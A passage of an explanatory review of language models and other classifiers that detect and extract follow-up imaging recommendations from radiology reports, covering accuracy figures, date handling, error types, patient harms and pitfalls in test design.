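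Hospitals still need labelled reports to measure how often this happens, and the source of those labels can distort the result. *Automating Pennsylvania Act 112* (Tripathi, 2025) describes a system that uses GPT-4 to find reports covered by a Pennsylvania law on notifying patients. The system uses ensemble prompting, which combines the answers to several prompts. The researchers assembled 500 abdominal reports in which the radiologist had used a macro, a template phrase that marks a report for follow-up, to recommend follow-up within 90 days. They also assembled 500 reports that recommended no follow-up or gave a later date.

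The purpose was to catch reports with recommendations whether or not the radiologist had used the macro. But any report that advised a scan in ordinary prose without the macro would be among the 500 negatives, and finding the advice would count as a false positive for GPT-4. Someone would have to reread the apparent false positives to know how many were errors.

The language model at Parkland in Dallas, one of the few systems with results from 2026, was 98.7% accurate on 10,000 test reports, Morton reports. Parkland built it because templates and macros had not reliably identified the patients who needed follow-up, according to Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging*. The accuracy figure alone is hard to judge because most reports need no follow-up.

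### What the prompt changes

The main advantage of instructions is that they make it easy to change what counts as a recommendation. A hospital that decides to include biopsies can add a sentence to a language model's prompt, whereas with a BERT model it would have to relabel the reports and train the model again. The prompt could also include a list like the one Abbasi's panel drew up, with its borderline cases. Carrodeguas and colleagues, for example, counted "MRI could be performed" as a recommendation but not "structure could not be well visualized".

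Park and colleagues found that overly detailed prompts for matching a recommendation to a later scan often led GPT-4o to wrong answers, and it sometimes rejected every candidate scan. A prompt tuned for one model may also need changes for another. The wording tuned for GPT-4o gave GPT-OSS-20B an F1 of 0.799, which rose to 0.828 when the researchers added an instruction to accept scans that address only some of the findings. They had tuned the wording on 60 reports and left these out of the final test, a sensible precaution because a prompt can fit its development reports too closely, as Northwestern's 14 patterns did.

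Examples in the prompt show the model what counts as a recommendation and what doesn't. The best evidence comes from work on critical findings, which are abnormalities a doctor must hear about quickly. Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025) reports that GPT-4 reached 90% precision and 87% recall when every prompt contained the same set of examples. According to *Out of the box LLMs flag critical radiology findings*, the researchers used 50 reports to develop the prompts, 77 as a source of examples and 125 for testing. They also used 180 chest X-ray reports from another collection.

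That study prompted the model to list true critical findings, known or expected ones, and equivocal ones separately, so that near misses had their own categories. A recommendation detector could likewise have separate lists for scans that are already booked and advice worded only as "consider", instead of having to label each one yes or no.

Nearly all of these systems read only the impression, which shortens the text and removes many descriptions that could cause false alarms. Northwestern found that its newer models did about as well on the impression alone as on the whole report. However, this approach misses advice that radiologists put only in the findings, and the software must first locate the impression, which may be difficult at a hospital where reports have no standard headings.

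A fixed output format lets other software read the answer. In the study by Park and colleagues, GPT-4o returned two fields, a 1 or 0 for the decision and then an explanation. Because a language model generates text in order, the explanation could help a reviewer but could not improve the decision. Asking for the relevant sentence from the report first would let the model base its decision on that sentence.

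How much the output format affects detection of recommendations is unknown. *Influence of structured output constraints* (April 2026) compared plain and structured prompts on the same 100 cases, using GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models. Its design would suit the question, but the task was to choose the right scan protocol based on a request form.

### Thirty-two methods on the same reports

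The largest comparison comes from Washington University in St. Louis (not the University of Washington in Seattle). *Large-Scale Evaluation of Machine Learning Models in Identifying Follow-Up Recommendations* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 methods, from traditional classifiers to GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, on 49,769 reports from 35,509 patients. The researchers ran each method separately on the findings and on the impression.

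The reports came from three sources at one medical centre. Experts had labelled 11,901 reports from the first ten days of 2015. Regular expressions had picked out another 32,959 from the following two years. Radiologists had marked follow-up while dictating the last 4,909, from 2018 to 2021. The researchers used 37,140 reports for training, 2,584 for adjusting the models and 10,045 for testing.

They added two outside tests on expert-labelled impressions. One used 2,000 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, the public collection that Jiang and colleagues sampled for CLEAR. The other used 100 CT reports from the study's own centre, dated January 2024, to see whether the methods still worked on reports written years after the training data.

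| Test | Best method | F1 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, 10,045-report internal test set | Hybrid network using Google's ready-made word representations | 0.835 (0.825–0.845) |
| Impression, 10,045-report internal test set | Recurrent network trained from scratch | 0.979 (0.976–0.982) |
| Impression, 2,000 MIMIC-CXR reports | GPT-4 with instructions | 0.969 (0.961–0.977) |
| Impression, 100 CT reports from 2024 | GPT-4 with instructions | 0.973 (0.937–1.000) |

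A fairly small network performed best on the impression. It reads the text in both directions and learns which words to weight most heavily. It was trained from scratch, starting with random numbers for each word and learning its vocabulary entirely from the hospital's reports. It outperformed GPT-4 on reports like those it had trained on, but GPT-4 was better on reports from elsewhere and from later years. Llama 3 did not come first on any of the four tests.

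The labels may explain part of this pattern. Regular expressions supplied about two-thirds of the 49,769 reports. If they also supplied the labels, a trained network could score well by imitating them, including their mistakes, and GPT-4 would be marked wrong whenever it classified a sentence correctly and the expressions did not. The network would lose that advantage in the two outside tests, where experts labelled the reports. It may instead have learned local phrasing that was no use elsewhere, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

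Radiologists put most of their advice in the impression, so a classifier that sees only the findings often has to guess from the abnormality whether the radiologist recommended anything. This probably explains the low score on findings far more than the quality of the methods does.

### Whether language models beat cheaper classifiers

Language models have shown no clear advantage on a hospital's own reports. Xiao and colleagues' small network had the best internal score, and Abbasi's BERT model did about as well on its own test. These scores are already so high that a stronger language model could improve on them only slightly.

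Results on related tasks are mostly similar. In Park and colleagues' matching task, GPT-4o with full reports had an F1 of 0.772, compared with 0.777 for a support vector machine and 0.775 for logistic regression. GPT-4o did better than both only when its input was shortened to the recommendation sentences, which another support vector machine extracted with an F1 of 0.87. The best system in the study therefore combined a lightweight classifier to find the recommendations with a language model to do the matching. The language model could not match any recommendation that the classifier missed.

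Language models beat models trained on labels when Park and colleagues tested them on incidental masses, but the task was to decide whether a finding needs follow-up, which requires more medical knowledge than recognising a written recommendation.

*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (August 2026) found that compact models trained on medical text detected errors in PET-CT reports better than general language models used with prompts alone. Fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B matched the compact models but needed far more computing time.

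The compact models could be good at catching some kinds of error and poor at catching others. One BERT model caught 97.1% of errors about disease status but only 11.0% of those that swapped left and right, while Google's Gemma 3 caught 84.6% of the left-right errors. An average score would hide that weakness, and a recommendation detector could similarly miss one kind of recommendation, such as advice that doesn't name a scan.

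Al Zaabi, Alshibli and colleagues (2025), in *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology*, reviewed 67 studies from 2022 to 2024 and judged BERT-type models more dependable than general language models for classifying reports. They based this mostly on tasks other than finding recommendations, such as grading thyroid nodules. The review lists only one study, by Abbasi's group, under identifying reports with recommendations. It also predates current models, which are much better at reading than GPT-4 was.

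Cost is therefore a better basis than accuracy for choosing a system. A small classifier is cheap to run on every report, but people must first label hundreds or thousands of reports, and must do so again whenever the definition of a recommendation changes. A language model costs more per report but needs almost no setup. A hospital that already has good labels and a settled scope would gain little from replacing a working BERT model, while one starting from nothing would probably do better with a language model.

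### Moving to another hospital

Applied Radiology's *AI Model for Identifying Recommended Imaging in Radiology Reports* (2023) relays the suggestion that other health systems could use Abbasi's BERT model without training it on their own reports. The evidence is a second test on 1,260 reports from other sites, where the model's precision was 99.2% and its recall 91.6%. The code is public, so this is easy to try.

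Those sites belonged to the same health system, so their radiologists may well have shared templates and training. Even so, recall fell by about seven percentage points. If 10% of the reports at the other sites contained a recommendation, the model missed about 11 of those reports, compared with 2 at its original site. The drop could be larger at a hospital with different reporting habits.

GPT-4's scores in the St. Louis study are better evidence of transfer, because the MIMIC-CXR reports came from a different institution. But they were all chest X-ray reports, which tend to be short. The CT test used only 100 reports, from the researchers' own centre, and its confidence interval runs from 0.937 to 1.000.

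A study at six institutions tested whether one prompt for labeling diagnoses could work at all of them. Moassefi and colleagues wrote the prompt at the Mayo Clinic and sent it to all six sites in a script that ran the same language model locally, so no reports had to leave the hospitals. According to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports*, the results were highly consistent across sites. Klenske writes in an RSNA bulletin that accuracy depended on how well structured the reports were. The model had more trouble with pneumonia, which radiologists often describe in ambiguous terms. Recommendations are often ambiguous too, so a hospital with unclear or poorly structured reports can expect lower scores than the published ones, whichever method it adopts.

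Testing a system locally takes many reports. At Boston's rate of 10%, a random sample of 1,000 reports would contain about 100 recommendations. If the system found 95 of them, its true recall could still be between about 89% and 98%.

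## Extracting the test, body part, time frame and reason

If a program only flags that a report contains a recommendation, a person still has to find the details. For the patient with the kidney stone, a clerk would have to open the report to learn that the patient needs a chest CT in six months. The type of scan also affects when the booking has to start. The American College of Radiology's *Recommendations Followed Up For Head CT*, a specification for software developers, calls for a message to the scheduler before the due date, and earlier for appointments that take longer to arrange.

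These details also matter when someone has to check whether the right scan took place, because patients often have other scans in the meantime. Park and colleagues collected 5,807 later reports for their 586 patients, about 10 each, and more than a third were on plain X-rays. The two medical students accepted a later report as the follow-up only if it covered the same part of the body and referred back to the original finding. Software is also worse at matching recommendations to later scans than at detecting them. In *Automated Tracking of Follow-Up Imaging Recommendations* (2019), which covers nearly 1.7 million examinations at two American centres, the detection algorithm was 97.9% accurate and the matching algorithm 76.5%.

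### A record for one sentence

Here is a structured record for "Recommend CT of the chest in 6 months", assuming the original scan was on 10 March 2026.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Imaging | "CT" |
| Scan type | CT | "CT" |
| Body part | Chest | "of the chest" |
| Time frame | 6 months | "in 6 months" |
| Due date | 10 September 2026 | Calculated from the date of the scan |
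| Strength | Firm | "Recommend" |
| Reason | (empty) | Not in this sentence |
| Condition | (empty) | The radiologist attached none |
| Contrast dye | (empty) | Not mentioned anywhere in the report |
| Further scans after this one | (empty) | Not mentioned anywhere in the report |

The reason is in the previous sentence, "Incidental 7 mm nodule in the left lung". A program that reads only the flagged sentence will leave the reason field empty. One that reads the whole impression can fill it in, but it could mistakenly pick the kidney stone, which is mentioned first.

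The other empty fields should stay empty. Scans to check a lung nodule seldom need contrast dye, so a model could reasonably guess "without contrast", but the clerk would then mistake the guess for the radiologist's instruction. The American College of Radiology's *Automated Follow up Program*, a similar specification, allows for such gaps by marking the scan type, any other action such as a biopsy, the anatomy and the time interval "if present". It also includes a confidence level but doesn't define the possible values.

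Most real recommendations would leave gaps in the record. HealthManagement's *Improving Radiology Recommendations with Targeted Interventions* covers the Boston research that Mass General Brigham also describes. The researchers call a recommendation actionable if it is complete in Guenette and colleagues' sense, with a scan type, a time frame and a reason. The share of recommendations at their hospital that met this standard rose from 5.6% at the start of the study to 42.3% after several years of training, feedback and a dedicated tool. In fields with few guidelines, the share can be even lower than 5.6%. *Actionability of Recommendations for Additional Imaging in Head and Neck Radiology* (2024) found that 170 of 4,382 recommendations (3.9%) were actionable. A conference talk reported in RSNA Daily Bulletin's *Using AI To Secure Imaging Follow-Up* (2022) gave a milder figure, with 66% of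 follow-up recommendations omitting details such as the scan type and time frame.

The Boston definition does not list the body part, perhaps because the name of an examination usually includes it. In the head and neck study, eight examinations, led by thyroid ultrasound and neck CT, accounted for more than 60% of the recommendations. A hospital could therefore use a fairly short list to match common phrases to the examinations in its booking system, and have a person match the rest.

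### The University of Washington system

Lau and colleagues built an early system for this task. They created a collection of 567 reports in which annotators had marked the recommendations and the words giving the reason, test and time frame. They then trained neural networks on these labels to work in two stages, first selecting the sentences that contain a recommendation and then labeling the words inside them. For the kidney stone report, the first stage should select the last sentence, and the second should label "CT of the chest" as the test, "in 6 months" as the time frame and nothing as the reason.

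The first stage reached an F1 of 0.92. The second scored lower, at 0.84 for the time frame, 0.73 for the test and 0.65 for the reason. If precision and recall were about equal, roughly a third of the reasons the software extracted were wrong, and it missed roughly a third of the real ones. Labelling errors may have lowered the scores a little, since the annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as advice.

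If the first stage of a two-stage design misses a sentence, the second stage never receives it and cannot extract the test, time frame or reason. The design also cannot recover a reason that the radiologist put in a neighbouring sentence.

When the researchers ran the software on 3.3 million reports, it found a time frame in 29% of the recommendations, though mammograms inflate this figure. It could convert the wording into a standard interval, from which a due date can be computed, for only about 20% of all recommendations. Roughly a third of the time frames remained as text that a scheduling program could not use.

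White and colleagues found somewhat more complete recommendations in Boston, where radiologists typed them into a dedicated box. Even there, 370 of 598 (61.9%) had no time frame, and another 28 (4.7%) had only an implied or vague one.

### Turning words into dates

Software converts a time frame into a date in three steps. It first finds the phrase, such as "in 3 months", and then rewrites it as a standard interval. Lau and colleagues' software turned "3 months" into P3M, where P stands for period and M for months. "Three months" and "3 mo" should produce the same code, so that differences in wording don't affect later steps. Finally, the software adds the interval to a starting date. This should normally be the date of the scan, which can be several days before the radiologist signs the report. For a scan on 10 March 2026, P3M gives 10 June 2026.

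Somebody also has to decide how far from that date a scan can be and still count as on time. The tracking system that Wandtke and Gallagher describe in *Closing the Loop*, at a community hospital in Canandaigua, New York, allowed one month on either side. White and colleagues allowed a third of the interval on either side. For the chest CT due on 10 September, the first rule accepts scans from 10 August to 10 October and the second from 10 July to 10 November. A scan on 20 October would be late only under the first rule.

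The table shows how other phrases convert if the original scan took place on the same day, 10 March 2026.

| Wording | What software can calculate | What it can't settle from the report |
|---|---|---|
| "In 6 to 12 months" | 10 September 2026 to 10 March 2027 | Which end to use as the due date |
| "Annually for 5 years" | 10 March of each year from 2027 to 2031 | Whether to stop early if nothing changes |
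| "At 6–12 months, then at 18–24 months" | Two separate periods | Whether the second counts from the original scan |
| "In the second trimester" | Nothing | When the pregnancy began, unless the report gives its stage |
| "After antibiotic treatment" | Nothing | When the treatment ends |

Ranges are common because guidelines use them. Lau and colleagues took the end of the range as the due date, and Wandtke and Gallagher also used the longest interval. That is sensible for reminders, because it avoids chasing patients who still have months left, but it works poorly for booking. If a scheduler sees only "10 March 2027", the patient is likely to get an appointment at the very end of the period, and any delay will then take the scan outside it. With a month's grace, the Canandaigua system would not look for a missing scan until 13 months after the first one. Software that stored only the end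 date might also label a scan at eight months as early, although it was within the radiologist's recommended range. Storing both the start and end dates avoids these problems with almost no extra work.

White and colleagues kept both ends of the recommended time frame but widened the range, so a scan advised for 6 to 12 months counted as on time if it was done between 4 and 16 months.

Recommendations for a series of scans are harder to extract. In the American College of Radiology's example, a patient should have a CT at 6 to 12 months and another at 18 to 24 months, after which tracking stops if the nodule has not changed. Tracking ends 24 months after the original scan, so both intervals must be counted from that scan. If a program counted the second interval from a first follow-up scan at nine months, its due date for the last CT would be nine months too late.

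Lau and colleagues' software failed on "second trimester" because the phrase gives a time relative to the pregnancy, not the scan. The ultrasound report usually gives the age of the fetus, so a current language model could probably work out the dates if it received the full text. In White and colleagues' antibiotics example, a program would also need the prescription record.

A scan can also take place too soon. In one of White and colleagues' cases, a radiologist saw enlarged lymph nodes near the lungs and advised another X-ray in 4 to 6 weeks to rule out cancer. A week later the patient came to the emergency department with chest pain and fever, and had an X-ray and a CT. A program that looked only for the next chest X-ray would count the follow-up as done, although a scan after one week may not show whether the nodes are shrinking. In Canandaigua, 10 patients had the recommended scan more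 than a month early, and in 7 of them it did not settle the question, so the radiologist recommended another. A program therefore needs an earliest acceptable date for the scan as well as a latest one.

Some tracking systems accept only complete entries. The Canandaigua system required a scan type and a due date for every recommendation and excluded conditional ones. Over 13 months, staff entered 881 recommendations, equal to 1.3% of the hospital's radiology exams, whereas other studies usually find recommendations in about a tenth of reports or more. Part of the difference is probably because radiologists had to flag the reports themselves and sometimes forgot, but the entry rules must also have excluded many recommendations.

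### Several recommendations in one report

Separate lists of tests and time frames are enough when a report contains a single recommendation. But if a report advises a chest CT in 6 months and a thyroid ultrasound in 12, the lists could include every detail without showing which time frame belongs to which test, and a scheduler could book the ultrasound for the wrong date. In White and colleagues' sample, 64 of 532 reports (12%) recommended more than one action.

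Steinkamp and colleagues designed their system around this problem, treating extraction as a series of questions. The first is "What are all of the recommendations in this report?" For each recommendation, five more questions then cover when it should happen, for what reasons, under what conditions, whether it is strong or weak, and whether the radiologist negated it.

Each follow-up question has to point to one recommendation, so the network receives the report along with a zero or one for each word, with ones marking that recommendation. To ask when the CT in the example is due, the system puts ones on "chest CT" and zeros everywhere else, and the correct answer is "in 6 months". To ask about the ultrasound, it marks the ultrasound instead. Because the network sees the whole report, it can find a reason several sentences away, unlike a system that reads one sentence at a time.

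Because the first question covers any action, the same method works for a biopsy, a blood test or a referral, and the questions about time and reason stay the same. The system returns "repeat head MRI" as a single phrase, so a hospital that wants separate fields for scan type and body part would have to add a step.

A recommendation can contain several details of the same type. In one report, the annotators marked both "annually" and "for 5 years" as time periods for a CT. Software that kept only "annually" would schedule scans with no end date. Multiple reasons are even more common, with 2,948 marked across the 1,820 recommendations.

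The system does not detect when two passages give the same advice, for instance when a supervising doctor repeats a trainee's recommendation. Steinkamp and colleagues left this out because it is difficult and often needs large sets of labelled data. A hospital using the system would have to merge duplicates itself while keeping separate requests apart, such as a mammogram recommendation for each breast.

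Steinkamp and colleagues scored the answers both strictly and leniently. Under the strict rule, the software had to return exactly the words the annotators had marked, so "head MRI" was wrong if they had marked "repeat head MRI". The lenient rule accepted any answer that overlapped with the marked words.

| Question | F1, exact words | F1, overlapping words |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation itself | 0.70 | 0.90 |
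| Time period | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Reason | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Condition | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The system also classified the strength and negation of recommendations almost perfectly. Strength was easier to classify because the annotators followed simple rules, labeling "is recommended" as strong and "consider" as weak. The F1 for negation was 1.00, but the test set contained only about 11 negated recommendations, and the researchers' confidence interval for recall goes down to 74%.

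The time score also needs careful interpretation because the annotators marked any indication of time, including "nonemergent" and "when patient's clinical condition permits". Software can extract both phrases correctly, but a scheduler can't get a date from either.

### GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3

Language models can also fill in the record. Yee's *Use ChatGPT-4 to extract additional imaging recs in radiology reports* describes a test by Kathryn Li and colleagues in Boston, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2025. They collected the impressions of 231 reports from August 2023, each with a recommendation for additional imaging, from five specialties including chest, abdominal and brain imaging. They used 25 impressions to write the prompt and the other 206 to test it on GPT-4 and its 2022 predecessor, GPT-3.5. A medical student and a radiologist from the relevant specialty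 judged whether each extracted detail was correct, and a third reviewer settled disagreements.

| Detail | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Errors by GPT-4 in 206 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan type | 85.4% | 94.2% | 12 |
| Body part | 77.2% | 86.9% | 27 |
| Time frame | 95.6% | 99.0% | 2 |
| Reason | 91.7% | 91.7% | 17 |

GPT-4's lead on the first three details was statistically significant. Yee's article does not report how often all four details were right in the same report, which is what a booking clerk would care about, but the error counts give a possible range. If GPT-4's 58 errors were all in different reports, it got 148 of 206 reports (72%) completely right. If they overlapped as much as possible, it got 179 right (87%). The same calculation gives a range of 50% to 77% for GPT-3.5.

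The time frame score looks surprisingly high, probably in part because "not stated" is easy to get right, but missing time frames can't account for all of it. If 62% of the test reports gave no time frame, as in White and colleagues' sample, about 78 reports would have one. Even if both of GPT-4's errors fell among those 78, it would have extracted 97% correctly. If all 9 of GPT-3.5's errors did too, its figure would be 88%, so the gap between the models may be wider than it looks. Every report contained a recommendation, so the test could not show whether either model would fill in a record for a report without one.

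The most recent result comes from the Parkland system in Dallas, which uses the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024. Morton reports that it extracted the timing, procedure and clinical reason with 94% accuracy in the 2026 study. GPT-4 averaged 95% across scan type, time frame and reason in the Boston test. A model that a hospital can run on its own computers therefore did about as well as one that it has to rent, though the two were tested on different reports and with different judges. Parkland's developers used 1,000 orders to adjust the prompt and did not retrain the model.

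It isn't clear whether the 94% refers to single details or to complete records. If it is an average over the three details, between 82% and 94% of the records were completely correct. The system flagged about 9,600 studies during three months of silent running, when it processed reports without affecting care. Even if 94% of complete records were correct, nearly 600 of those records would have contained an error.

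### Which details are hardest

The time frame was the easiest detail to extract in the tests by Lau and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. In Steinkamp and colleagues' study it had no clear lead, and when scored on overlapping words it came slightly below the reason. A time frame is usually short, often contains a number and a unit, and tends to be next to the test it belongs to. Radiologists also phrase it in few ways. Steinkamp and colleagues' annotators marked 796 time periods, with only 224 different wordings.

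The reason had the lowest score in Lau and colleagues' study and, under the strict rule, in Steinkamp and colleagues' too. The lenient scores suggest that the difficulty was largely in deciding where the answer begins and ends. Steinkamp and colleagues' system nearly always found the right passage but marked a few words more or fewer than the annotators had, which is easy to do when a reason runs over several sentences. "7 mm nodule", "incidental 7 mm nodule" and "incidental 7 mm nodule in the left lung" would be equally useful to a clerk, but only one of them can count as an exact match. When Li and colleagues' reviewers judged whether the answer was correct, the two GPT models got the reason right about nine times in ten.

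GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the most difficulty extracting the body part. Neither of the older systems extracted it separately, so they can't be compared on this detail. Radiologists often leave out the body part because the surrounding text makes it obvious, as in "MRI may be helpful" after describing a spot in the liver. The model then has to infer the body part, and a wrong inference could send the patient for the wrong scan.

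The body part can also have two reasonable answers. The nodule is in the lower lobe of the left lung, but the scan should cover the chest. The American College of Radiology's specification gives "right lower lobe" as an example entry for anatomy. That is the site of the finding, since a CT isn't ordered for a single lobe. Some of GPT-4's 27 errors may have come from this confusion. Separate fields for the site of the finding and the region to scan would remove it, and the site field would also help a program recognise the right follow-up later.

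The scan type is harder to extract than some fields and easier than others. It is normally a single word, but the radiologist may offer a choice of scans, or may recommend "further evaluation" without naming a scan, as happened 57 times in Steinkamp and colleagues' sample. In both cases, a model may choose a scan on the radiologist's behalf.

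## Missed and invented recommendations: how they are measured and whom they harm

Extraction software can miss a recommendation, invent one, or copy a real one incorrectly. The table illustrates each error with short made-up report lines.

| Error | Report | Software's output | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed recommendation | "Recommend CT of the chest in 6 months" | Nothing | Nobody books the scan unless the referrer noticed the advice |
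| Invented recommendation | "Incidental 7 mm nodule in the left lung" | Chest CT in 6 months | The patient has a scan that no radiologist advised |
| Description turned into an action | "Chest tube in place" | Place a chest tube | A clinician has to find out whether the patient needs a second tube |
| Wrong interval or body part | "MRI of the liver in 3 months" | MRI of the liver in 3 weeks | The scan takes place too early to show a change |
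| Dropped condition | "Repeat X-ray if symptoms persist" | Repeat X-ray | The clinic calls back a patient who has recovered |
| Advice tied to the wrong finding | "Simple kidney cyst. 7 mm lung nodule. Recommend CT in 6 months." | CT in 6 months for the kidney cyst | A clinician cancels the scan because the cyst is harmless |

The last three errors may not affect a score. If researchers score whole reports, the software's answer for the liver MRI counts as correct, because it flagged a report that contains advice. If they score scan type, body part and time frame separately, it gets two out of three. If they require the complete record to match, the one mistake counts as two errors, because the 3-month MRI is missing and the 3-week MRI is invented. An F1 for flagging reports, such as the 0.97 for GPT-4 in the St. Louis study, therefore doesn't measure wrong intervals or dropped conditions.

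### Delayed diagnoses and malpractice claims

The best evidence on harm from missed advice comes from lung nodules. In *Prevalence and consequences of non-adherence to an evidence-based approach*, Wayne, Prescott and colleagues (2022) compared the care of 314 University of Michigan patients, whose nodules were found incidentally from 2012 to 2014, with a set guideline-based path. They counted a cancer diagnosis as delayed if it came more than three months after the estimated chance of cancer passed 15%.

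Care departed from the path for 69 patients, mostly because they did not have the right follow-up CT. Five of the 69 (7.2%) had their cancer diagnosis delayed, two of them by more than six months. None of the other 245 patients had a delayed diagnosis, but this is partly true by definition, because a long wait with a suspicious nodule counts as a departure from the path. The study did not measure whether the delays shortened anyone's life.

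Short delays in follow-up may do little harm. *Stage at Diagnosis Following Delay to Interval Scans for Indeterminate Nodules* covers 2,001 people in a lung screening programme who had a follow-up CT that was due after about three months. The scan was about a month or more late for 709 of them, and the proportion with cancer did not change significantly with the delay. However, cancers were less often at the earliest stage, IA, among people scanned after six months (2 of 6) than among those scanned within six months (62 of 81). Six cancers are too few to support a firm conclusion. Everyone in this analysis also came back within a year, which patients whose recommendations are missed may not do.

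The size and risk of the finding probably matter more than the delay alone. According to *Receipt of Recommended Follow-up Care After a Positive Lung Cancer Screening Examination*, a late scan is unlikely to matter much for nodules with a very low risk of cancer, while the effect on high-risk nodules is unclear. It cites a comparison of patients with stage I lung cancer who had surgery within 30 days or after 90 to 120 days. Patients with the smallest tumours survived equally well after either wait, but those with larger tumours did worse after the longer one.

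Malpractice records are a rougher measure. *Malpractice in Radiology* (2013) cites a nationwide American study in which diagnostic errors led to 14.83 claims per 1,000 person-years, poor communication with the referrer to 0.71, and failure to recommend additional imaging to 0.41. *Radiology reporting* (2018) calls failed communication a frequent cause of litigation because it was the fourth most common main allegation against American radiologists in 1997. Both can be true because diagnostic errors account for so many of the claims that even a high-ranking cause can be rare.

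*Malpractice claims for pancreatic cancer in Norway* (2026) found that about 22% of claimants won compensation, with an average payment of 525,000 kroner (about €45,000). Missed findings on scans and late communication of results were recurring reasons. In Finland, delayed diagnosis accounted for 29% of compensated imaging claims, according to *Investigating errors in medical imaging* (2021). The outcome depended on the effect of the delay. One patient whose breast cancer was diagnosed six months late received nothing because the delay had not changed the treatment or the outlook, while a delay of about two years in another case led to compensation.

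These figures do not separate out cases where nobody followed the radiologist's written recommendation. Because the radiologist did recommend the scan, a patient harmed this way might well bring a claim against the referrer, which would not appear in statistics on radiologists. Some patients never learn that the radiologist made a recommendation.

### Unneeded scans, biopsies and lost trust

In the Michigan study, 21 patients had an invasive procedure for a benign nodule, while 5 had a delayed cancer diagnosis. Seven of the 21 had surgery. Fifteen had received the care that the guideline path called for, so even correct follow-up can cause this harm. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because 13 of the 21 had sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) or an infection, which a biopsy may have helped to diagnose. These patients also had real nodules, whereas an invented recommendation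 would often send a healthier patient for a scan, so biopsies should be rarer.

Even an unneeded scan can lead to more tests. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that 11.4% to 19.6% of screening CTs in ordinary practice need further follow-up. People in screening programmes have an unusually high risk of lung cancer, so the share should be lower among other patients, but it will not be zero.

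RSNA lists unnecessary tests and added radiation (from CT and X-rays, not MRI or ultrasound) among the possible effects of excessive follow-up advice. Invented advice also takes up appointments. *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark* counted 83,004 chest CTs among nodule patients from 2018 to 2022, at least 5.2% of all chest CTs in the country, so follow-up already uses a good deal of scanner time. There is little evidence on anxiety. The risk is probably greatest where patients read a model's output directly, with no clinician to notice that the radiologist made no recommendation.

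Northwestern's adrenal gland alerts are a clearer example of lost staff trust. The hospital group switched them off after two months of frequent false alarms, which meant that it also missed real recommendations the alerts would have caught.

### How many flags are right

The share of false alarms that staff see depends on how many reports contain advice, as well as on the software. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of reports without advice that the software correctly leaves alone. With *p* as the share of reports that contain advice:

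precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this to software with 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity, using the 12.7% that Carrodeguas and colleagues found in Boston and the 5% at Northwestern.

| Out of 1,000 reports | 12.7% contain advice | 5% contain advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with advice | 127 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 123 | 48.5 |
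| Missed | 4 | 1.5 |
| Reports without advice | 873 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 26 | 28.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 63% |

When recommendations are rarer, the same software's share of wrong flags rises from about one in six to more than one in three. If 5% of reports contain a recommendation, perfect sensitivity would raise precision only from 63% to 64%, whereas raising specificity from 97% to 99.5% would bring it to 91%.

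The Parkland test in Dallas allows a similar estimate from real data. Morton reports that the model correctly flagged 513 of 10,000 reports and was 98.7% accurate, so it made about 130 errors. Radiology Business reports that the model identified 97% of the recommendations, so it must have missed about 16. The other 114 or so errors would be false alarms, and about 82% of the model's flags would be correct.

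During three months of silent running, the model flagged 8% of 120,000 studies, compared with an estimated 6% in the test. The difference could come from a different mix of scans or from a higher false-alarm rate than in the test.

### Are misses always worse?

There is a good argument for tolerating false alarms when a person checks every flag, because the checker can dismiss an invented recommendation in a minute or two but never sees the reports the software didn't flag. Parkland carries out over 500,000 imaging studies a year. At the estimated rates, that would mean about 5,700 false alarms and 800 missed recommendations. Dismissing the false alarms at two minutes each would take 190 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work. Few hospitals would refuse that much extra work if it meant catching even a few cancers earlier.

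An invented recommendation can be a worse error than a missed one. A recommendation that the software misses is still in the report, and many referrers act on it without help. An invented one exists only in the software's output, and if a program books scans or writes to patients automatically, nobody may check it against the report. The seriousness of an error also depends on the recommended action. Missing a suggestion to repeat an ultrasound of a harmless-looking cyst is surely less serious than inventing a recommendation for a biopsy.

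Checking is also less reliable than the argument requires. A reviewer will easily spot a flag on a report that contains no advice, but may not notice "3 weeks" where the radiologist wrote "3 months" if the rest of the record is right. Reviewers who see too many wrong flags may also start to skim, as the second pair of readers in the study by Lau and colleagues may have done.

A hospital can choose how sensitive to make the software by deciding how many false alarms it will accept to find one more recommendation. If it will accept 20, it should keep raising the sensitivity as long as each additional recommendation found brings fewer than 20 new false alarms. The number should be high for lung nodule recommendations that a person checks, and much lower for a system that contacts patients directly.

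### Test sets that hide errors

A test can reveal invented recommendations only if it includes reports that contain none. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, they excluded the 19 of their 250 reports that had no recommendation. Nineteen would have been too few anyway, because even if GPT-4 had correctly returned nothing for all of them, its true rate of inventing recommendations could have been as high as about 15%.

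Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026), in *RadAnnotate*, show how much this can matter on a related task. They trained small models to mark findings in chest X-ray reports, with a separate model for uncertain findings such as "possible edema". That model's precision was 0.83 on sentences that all contained an uncertain finding, but 0.49 on the full set of 511 sentences, most of which contained none. The two versions of the model were trained somewhat differently, and recall rose from 0.69 to 0.82, so the test set does not account for the whole drop. Shetty and colleagues still give the missing negative sentences as the main reason the earlier scores were higher.

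Preselecting test reports with an earlier filter hides misses and inflates recall. Suppose 100 reports contain recommendations and a keyword search finds 80 of them. Researchers test new software on those 80, and it finds 76, for a recall of 95%. The keyword search missed the other 20 because of their unusual wording, and the new software would find only 5 of them. Its recall across all 100 reports would be 81%, but the test would not show this. This is a concern for the St. Louis comparison, where text patterns selected most of the reports, though less so for its two outside tests.

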